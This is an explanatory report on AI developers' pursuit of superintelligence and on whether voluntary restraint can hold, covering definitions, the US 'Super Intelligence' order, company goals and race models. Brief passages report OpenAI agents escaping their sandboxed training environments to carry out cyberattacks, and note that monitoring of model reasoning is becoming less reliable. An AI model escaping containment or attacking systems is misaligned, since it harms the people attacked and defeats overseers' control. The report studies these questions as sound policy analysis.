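# AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence and the limits of voluntary restraint

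## What are superintelligence and voluntary restraint?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Several leading AI companies openly say they are building towards one, and many of their leaders also say it could be catastrophic. Voluntary restraint is a company's decision to slow, limit or withhold AI development when no law requires it. The practical question is whether competing companies will hold back when they believe they should. The companies that matter most are frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

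### Superintelligence and AGI

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the word for a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. To qualify, a system must be far better than humans, and in nearly all of these fields. Chess programs have long been far better than any human, but only at chess. A system slightly better than a competent professional at every job would not qualify either, because its advantage would be too small.

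Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, makes the margin more exact by grading performance within a single domain. A machine is subhuman if it does worse than most people and par-human if it does about as well. It is weakly superhuman if it beats everyone most of the time, strongly superhuman if it beats everyone by a significant margin, and optimal if nothing could do better. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because in some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, even perfect play can't beat a careful human player.

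Some writers define superintelligence more strictly, as a system more capable than humanity as a whole. The distinction matters because someone could consistently believe that people could live safely alongside a machine smarter than any individual, but not alongside one smarter than everyone combined.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, is a lower bar than superintelligence, though how much lower is disputed. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Fortune (2026) contrasted his claim with some recent research papers that concluded the opposite, and noted that the term has no universally accepted definition. A company's promise to stop at AGI would therefore mean very little unless the company also said how it would measure AGI.

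The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that AGI would very likely lead to superintelligence. He reasons that if engineers can build a machine equal to a human mind, they can improve it beyond that level, as they have improved most technologies, and then keep improving it. Bostrom also pointed to the speed of computer hardware, noting that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. But the route to superintelligence that worries people most in 2026 is the use of AI to do AI research.

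### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. The loop works like this:

1. Researchers use their current model to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next model.
2. The next model arrives sooner, or turns out stronger, than it would have without that help. It is also better at AI research.
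3. Researchers hand it more of the work, including decisions they used to make themselves, such as which experiment to run.
4. If each round speeds up the following one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, progress accelerates. If not, it levels off.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for the end point of the loop, where researchers are no longer necessary because an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company writes that it has not reached that point yet and that the outcome is not inevitable.

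The early rounds are under way. According to internal Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, Claude models write over 90 percent of the company's code, and average output per engineer had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. The Decoder rightly called the real productivity gain unclear, since writing more code doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed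 about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which most research problems lack. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. That is a lot to infer from one company's data, and Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

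### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, which is far broader than superintelligence. On September 19 President Donald Trump asked followers on social media to vote on a new name for artificial intelligence. Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would say "super intelligence" from then on. Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On September 29 he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which makes "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the terms for federal letters, websites, reports and policy papers.

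The order renames AI as SI, but *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (Wiley Rein, 2026) explains that, for now, SI has the meaning federal law already gives to AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. This definition includes email spam filters. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording, as do earlier orders such as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also from 2026. The federal meaning may change, because Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, or until late November, to draft a statutory definition of SI for Congress.

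The government's word for AI in general already had a narrower technical meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called it "an existing term of art", and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) relays a remark by the news site Axios that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke the technical idea at all. The day after the UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, by which they meant one type of AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Under the federal definition, the same ban would also cover spam filters. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced by early October, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, takes its name from the government's broader usage. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence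 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members.

When the term is written as two capitalized words, it usually has the federal sense, and when it is one lowercase word, it usually has Bostrom's. But the opening summary of *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), an analysis for privacy professionals, spells the government's term as one word.

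### Where a developer can hold back

A frontier model passes through training, internal use and release, and a company can hold back at any of these stages. One way is a pause, a temporary stop to some training, testing or release. Another is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without stopping it.

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, over weeks or months and on large numbers of specialised chips, until it performs well. A developer can decline to start a training run, cap its computing power, stop it midway, or leave out training that produces a dangerous skill. Restraint in training affects how capable AI becomes more directly than any other kind. It is expensive because idle chips still cost money, and outsiders have few ways to notice it. Models can also cause harm during training. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the sealed-off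 computer environments in which the company was training them and carried out cyberattacks.

A company's own staff usually get a working model first. Restraint at this stage means limiting who can use the model and for what, for example by cutting off its internet access or keeping it out of the research that will produce its successor. Recursive self-improvement makes internal use matter far more than it once did, because a model that no customer sees can still speed up development of the next one. The public may not know that such a model exists.

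Release is the stage outsiders can see, when the developer sells access to the model or publishes the model itself for anyone to download and run, which is harder to reverse. At this stage, a company can delay the release, admit only selected customers, block certain uses or shelve the model. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes an executive order under which the US government seeks exclusive access to frontier models for 30 days before they go to market.

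A company that withholds a model from the public while its researchers keep using it gives up revenue and protects the public from misuse of that model, but it slows its own progress towards superintelligence little, if at all. A developer that announces it is "holding back" therefore needs to specify the stage at which it is doing so, such as internal use or public release.

### From a company's choice to a binding rule

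Restraint also varies in how firmly it ties the company down. The table runs from the loosest arrangement to the tightest.

| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's choice | Its managers, often without publishing anything | Nobody outside | Nothing; managers can reverse it the same day |
| A public promise | The company | Journalists, researchers and staff, from whatever they can see | Embarrassment, and some trust among customers and recruits |
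| A joint industry code | Several companies together | The signatories, or a body they pay for | Criticism from the other signatories; at most, expulsion |
| A code backed by the threat of law | Companies, with officials pressing them | Officials as well as the industry | A law that the companies would like less |
| A binding rule | A legislature or regulator | A public authority that can demand records | Fines or orders, possibly an order to stop |

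A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that no authority can enforce as such. The most detailed ones are safety frameworks, in which companies set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers a stronger measure. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment can still end up in court if customers or investors relied on it, but for misleading them rather than for the conduct itself, such as faster training.

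A joint code spares each company the fear of being the only one to slow down, if every company signs and follows it. A president's attendance at the signing does not make the code law. Technology executives signed such an accord at the White House on the day of the renaming order. *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the trade paper Deadline, calls it a "morally binding" pact.

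The threat of legislation works only to the extent that companies believe it. If they expect legislation, they have reason to prefer a code they can accept, and to keep to it. Without that expectation, the arrangement becomes more like an ordinary industry code. Vice President JD Vance said that same day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Whatever its merits, that preference probably weakens any threat behind a code.

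How binding a rule is doesn't determine how strict it is. A statute with heavy fines can require only that a company publish its safety framework, whatever the framework contains. A company's voluntary decision to cancel a training run limits it far more, though only while the company keeps to that decision.

### When restraint holds

Restraint holds if it survives when it is costly, when rivals do not match it, and when outsiders can check it.

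Restraint counts here only if the company gives something up, because companies often delay products that are not ready. A delay that a developer would have wanted anyway is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a finished model, waiting customers and investors to satisfy.

Rivals matter because they may continue development while a company holds back. The company might sincerely accept losing a few months' revenue but still reverse course if a competitor pulls ahead, perhaps reasoning that a less careful developer would otherwise reach superintelligence first. A promise with an exception for that situation may be honest, but it does not hold under the competitive pressure that restraint has to withstand. Law changes this condition more than the others because it also binds rivals, at least within its own territory.

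Checking is the condition that outsiders most easily take for granted. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access a cooperative company can give and how much it may still withhold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and investor, objected that this made the conclusions too hard to verify. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made checking harder, but answered that full disclosure would show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the danger. His defence is reasonable, but the public still has to rely on METR's word.

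METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The reviewers' access also revealed this disagreement, which readers of Anthropic's own account would have missed. When a threshold is supposed to trigger restraint, whoever judges whether a model has crossed it largely controls whether the restraint happens.

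Verifying a slowdown would be even harder. METR had 11 weeks, internal data and Anthropic's cooperation, but its estimate of the company's speed still ranged from barely faster than before to almost three times as fast. A developer could cut its pace by a third and stay well within that range.

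## Which companies say they are building superintelligence?

Most of the leading AI developers are open about their goals. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and Alibaba say they are working towards superintelligence, and Elon Musk describes his own AI business in similar terms. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly use other words, although what Anthropic describes comes close to superintelligence. The companies differ much more in what they mean by superintelligence and in what, if anything, would make them stop pursuing it.

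### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, originally aimed to build AGI. In January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post called *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

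In the June essay, Altman proposes that developers should first solve the alignment problem, by which he means reliably getting AI systems to pursue what people collectively want over the long term. Then they should make superintelligence cheap and widely available. This makes alignment a condition for distributing superintelligence, but Altman did not say whether OpenAI would refrain from building one that it had not yet learned to align.

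Most of his dates are for milestones short of superintelligence. He predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and they did. Later in 2025, he said he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). That is a looser target than superintelligence, since a chess program already does something no person can. In August 2026 he said that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI.

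OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals on taxes, working hours and public wealth published in April, defines the company's larger goal. According to The Decoder, the company means AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. This is harder than outperforming humans who work alone. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, so those programs would have failed OpenAI's test at chess. A system that passed the test across nearly all cognitive work would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, or very close to one.

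OpenAI is pursuing superintelligence by automating its own research. In a livestream in autumn 2025, Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set targets of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed the automated researcher first among three company goals, but wrote only that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) returned to the firmer wording of the 2028 target.

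In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern target. The company defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. But the agents still needed a lot of supervision. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced.

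In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) expects the current pace of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. He does not think greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the field as a whole, but OpenAI directs its work toward doing so because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

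In its companion post, OpenAI extends the promise to slowing or stopping the development and release of any system it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This goes well beyond Altman's 2025 position, but OpenAI would still decide when a risk has become unacceptable.

Altman's tone changed quickly that summer. In late July he called superintelligence "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Fortune, 2026). In early September he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Someone could believe both, but an investor and a regulator would come away with quite different impressions.

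### Meta and Microsoft

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. It hired Alexandr Wang to lead the division after investing $14.3 billion in his data company, Scale AI. A month later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" because Meta had begun to see its systems slowly improve themselves.

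Zuckerberg wants everyone to have their own superintelligence, probably accessed through smart glasses, that would help them pursue their goals and "be a better friend". He contrasts this with unnamed rivals who, he says, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on a share of the output. He does not define superintelligence or set a performance threshold in the essay, so it is hard to tell whether he means a system far beyond the best humans or an extremely good assistant. He also gives no delivery date, though he calls the rest of the decade "the decisive period" for the technology's direction.

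Meta's one-sentence safety condition is that it will need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source", meaning which models it publishes for anyone to download. The condition doesn't limit what Meta trains. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read it as a sign that Meta might pull back from open release, which it had championed. Keeping a model private also protects it from competitors, so Meta would give up less by being cautious than it seems to.

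Microsoft began pursuing superintelligence later because its partnership agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). After new terms lifted those limits, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on November 6, 2025.

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes superintelligence much as Bostrom does, as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks, but says Microsoft is building something else. Its "humanist superintelligence" would consist of systems that tend to be specific to one domain, have limited autonomy, and always serve people. His main example is medical diagnosis. A Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 85 percent of a set of notoriously hard published cases, while doctors working without colleagues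 or reference books managed about 20 percent. Like a chess program, a system that far ahead in only one field isn't a superintelligence by the usual definition, and Suleyman considers it easier to control for that reason.

Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how humans would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, summarised the policy as human control at the expense of maximum capability. That is a real constraint, because it means accepting a less capable product. But Suleyman does not specify how much autonomy is too much, or who would measure it.

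Microsoft's later statements sound more like those of an ordinary competitor. In March 2026 the company reorganised so that Suleyman could concentrate on superintelligence. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman told staff that the mission was to deliver world-class models over the next five years, which would also improve Microsoft's products and cut the cost of running them. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, published in June, Suleyman (2026) announced seven models for tasks such as transcription, coding and image generation, and called humanist superintelligence the "ultimate goal". He also promised a rapid increase in computing power over the following year.

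### Safe Superintelligence and SpaceXAI

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company intends to make its systems more capable as quickly as it can, provided that safety "always remains ahead". Taken literally, this is the strictest condition any of these companies has set, because the company would have to stop work whenever safety fell behind. It has not explained how it would compare safety with capability.

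The mission statement includes no date. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever guessed that a system that could learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was five to 20 years away. He also said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually so that the world could get used to it, which softened the original plan to go straight to superintelligence.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the universe". His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026, and it is now called SpaceXAI. Musk's predicted dates for superintelligence are the earliest and the least reliable. In June 2025 he defined digital superintelligence as AI smarter than any human at anything, and said it might arrive that year and would certainly arrive by the next. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI smarter than any human might come by the end of 2026 and no later than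 2027, and that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined around 2030 or 2031. His 2025 definition covers every task but doesn't specify how much smarter than humans the AI must be. The AI he forecasts for 2030 or 2031 would easily meet the definition of superintelligence, including the stricter version that compares a machine with humanity as a whole.

Musk has argued since xAI's launch that an AI built to be as curious and truth-seeking as possible would favour humanity, because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. This theory of safe design does not commit him to holding anything back if it is wrong.

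### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each absorbing information and acting at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

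Whether Amodei's "powerful AI" counts as superintelligence depends on whether one considers a single copy or the whole "country" of copies. One copy might be only somewhat better than the best human in its field. But Bostrom's book allows for superintelligence through speed or large numbers of minds working together, as well as through quality of thought. Millions of tireless copies with the ability of Nobel laureates, working at fifty times human speed, would greatly exceed any human or human institution at nearly all intellectual work. "Powerful AI" is therefore superintelligence under a less alarming name, or close enough that the difference matters little for policy.

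In his 2024 essay, he wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026, and in 2026 he wrote that he expected it in "much less than 5 years". Anthropic sets its safety conditions in a framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says it is building AGI and has defined the term more carefully than the other companies. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, grades general systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. Systems at the fourth level, "virtuoso", match or beat 99 percent of skilled adults. Systems at the fifth beat everyone, and the paper calls them artificial superintelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025 by Shah and colleagues at the company, plans for systems at the fourth level and calls it plausible that they will exist by 2030.

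Google DeepMind's stated target is just short of superintelligence. Shah and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at human level. The company expects to pass through the fourth level and has announced no intention of stopping there, so it is heading toward superintelligence, as OpenAI is. Like Anthropic, it sets out its safety conditions in a framework of capability thresholds.

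### Alibaba and other Chinese developers

The clearest Chinese statement comes from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group behind the Qwen models. At its annual cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu said that AGI was now certain but only a beginning, and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, then exceeds them by improving itself. He defined the stages by capability and included no safety test between them. Wu gave no year for the last stage, but he promised that Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already committed over three years.

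Other Chinese developers mostly talk about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called AGI his company's destination. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, told CNBC in September 2025 that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 while still falling well short in many others. Chinese models trail the best American models by some months, but Alibaba's stated goal is as ambitious as OpenAI's.

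### The promises side by side

| Company | What it says it is building | By when | Safety condition | Meets Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence, by way of an automated AI researcher | Researcher by March 2028; no firm date for superintelligence | Will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard | Yes, or very nearly |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | No date; this decade is "decisive" | Care over which models to publish | Unclear, as Meta sets no bar |
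| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | No date | Human control comes before capability | Mostly no; specialised and limited systems |
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence and nothing else | No company date; Sutskever's guess is 5 to 20 years from 2025 | Safety "always remains ahead" | Yes in name, without a published bar |
| SpaceXAI | AI smarter than any human, then than all humans | 2026 or 2027, then about 2030 | A truth-seeking design | Yes, at the later date |
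| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Within "much less than 5 years" of 2026 | Safeguards tied to capability | Yes, counting all the copies together |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Plausibly by 2030 | Safeguards tied to capability | No, but it expects no ceiling there |
| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | No date | None between its three stages | Yes |

In the statements above, only OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence make a general promise that would stop development itself. Meta's promise covers release, and Microsoft's covers what kind of system to build. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's promises depend on the details of their frameworks.

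### Do they mean it?

A common view is that all of this is marketing. These companies need enormous sums from investors and compete for a small number of researchers, and the promise of superintelligence attracts both better than the promise of modest software improvements. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, called *The Gentle Singularity* a classic example of Altman hyping AGI and presenting his company as close to it. Goldman (2026) interviewed critics who saw the grand proposals in OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism". Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked why such an expensive project came with such an underwhelming pitch on Instagram.

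Microsoft is the best example in support of this view. Any company can call a division a superintelligence team, and the jobs listed for Microsoft's team in the March memo, such as cheaper computing and better office software, are ones any corporate AI group would have. Microsoft's seven models of June 2026 would look much the same without the word "superintelligence".

Spending is better evidence than names, but it is ambiguous. Meta told investors in January 2026 to expect $115 billion to $135 billion of capital expenditure that year. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing infrastructure by 2030, down from an earlier plan of $1.4 trillion. The data centres this money pays for also run chatbots and advertising systems, so a company might build them even if it expected only a very good business and not superintelligence.

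Safe Superintelligence's stated goal is harder to explain as a sales pitch, because the company had nothing to sell for two years. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts its fundraising at $7 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that it still had no product in July, when Nvidia's investment gave it the means to expand its computing power tenfold within a year. The goal could still be a pitch to investors, but the company spends their money on research towards superintelligence.

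The opportunities a company gives up are more telling. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but has chosen not to prioritise it, because automated AI research and alignment seem more urgent. Mathematical breakthroughs are excellent publicity, so a company interested mainly in appearances would probably have prioritised them. He also admits that OpenAI's main method for catching misbehaviour, reading the model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. This admission seems unlikely to win over customers, even though talk of danger can advertise how powerful a product is.

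A company's stated goal can also be both sincere and promotional. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter piece sympathetic to fast progress, describes *The Gentle Singularity* as a serious essay meant both to inform and to persuade, while noting that Altman is not a disinterested observer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, also took the goal at face value, but complained that Altman was making it sound safe when "the default is for everything to be not fine". On that reading, Altman does intend to build superintelligence, and the marketing is his reassurance about safety.

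The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence are sincere about building superintelligence, but it is less clear that Microsoft and Meta are. Their sincerity affects how much weight their safety conditions deserve. A company that doesn't expect to build superintelligence can easily promise restraint, because it never expects to have to keep the promise. OpenAI expects its promise to apply within a few years, and keeping it would mean holding back the automated researcher it has organised its research around.

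## Why is it hard for one company to slow down alone?

A company that slows down by itself takes on all of the disadvantage but gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals can still cause the disaster it fears. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international way to slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma in the title is a game economists use to explain why people who would all gain from cooperating may still fail to do it.

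### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. Each outcome gives each company a score that covers both its profits and its safety. The scores are made up for illustration.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **A races** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

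If two competing companies both slow down, they share the market and have time to make their systems safe. If only one slows down, it loses customers and staff to the other, which takes most of the market, and it still faces the danger from unsafe systems. If both race, neither gets ahead and both face that danger.

A can work out what to do as follows:

1. If B holds back, A gets 8 by holding back and 10 by racing, so racing is better.
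2. If B races, A gets 2 by holding back and 4 by racing, so racing is better again.
3. A should therefore race whatever it expects B to do.
4. B faces the same numbers and also races. Both get 4, when both could have had 8.

This can happen even if neither company is greedy or careless. Both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, and both can say so sincerely. A promise doesn't help if breaking it carries no penalty. Even if A is certain that B will keep its word, A gets 10 by racing and only 8 by holding back. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would solve the problem. If the companies face the same choice repeatedly, each can also respond to what the other did last time.

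In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin writes that the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead even if it is sure the other will hold back. A company that would slow down given that assurance must prefer mutual restraint to a lone lead. So either the real payoffs favor restraint more than those in the table do, or the companies would keep going even with the assurance they ask for.

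### "Racing to the Precipice"

The two-company game treats racing as all or nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a model of how much safety competing teams would give up in order to win. It has four main variables:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum.
- **Safety effort** runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
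- **Enmity** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- **The number of teams** is how many are competing.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety effort. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth zero to everybody. For example, a team with capability 1.4 and the maximum safety effort of 1 scores 0.4 and loses to a team with capability 1.0 and safety effort 0.5, which scores 0.5. The world then faces a 50 percent chance of disaster.

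In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, which matters more to it the higher its enmity. The cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when these two effects balance, at a safety effort of

*safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)*

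or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams lower the result because a team that seldom expects to win has less to lose by being reckless.

The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
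| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams always raises the danger if teams know either nothing or everything about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the danger when the maximum capability is high. In that version of the model, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

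Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader decides how careful to be based on the size of its lead, and it drops nearly all its precautions if a rival is right behind it. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't adjust its precautions in this way.

### How well the model fits today's industry

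The current race resembles the model's most dangerous case, a close race between teams that can see each other's progress. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as too close to call, after insiders concluded in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. Companies can test a rival's model within hours of its release, but they know much less about the models it keeps for internal use.

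Some evidence also suggests that people react to a rival as the model predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers repeatedly choose between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. People chose the unsafe kind more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. The evidence is weak because the study's pre-registered predictions failed and the findings about rivals came from later exploration of the data. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

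Other assumptions in the model match AI development poorly. The race has a single finish line, and only the winner's precautions matter, but real companies sell one AI system after another, and a company in third place could also cause a catastrophe. Teams in the model know exactly how safe they are, which no developer does. Every precaution in the model also slows a team down, although some safety work improves the product, such as training an AI system to do what its user asked.

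The finding about knowledge depends on teams in the model choosing only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms adjust their speed continuously as they watch each other. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain there, because a firm can build a bigger secret lead before its rival responds. Secrecy therefore helps only when companies can't respond to each other's moves. Today's companies can, so the case for keeping them ignorant of each other's progress is weak.

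Armstrong and colleagues modelled safety effort. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models speed, defined as the share of computing power that each lab spends on making AI more capable. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are better for comparing policies than for making predictions.

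If just one of Gan's labs adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Even if a lab halves the share of its computing power that it spends on research, from 50 to 25 percent, it arrives only about four months later, because its total computing power keeps growing.

### Why a small lead matters more when AI does the research

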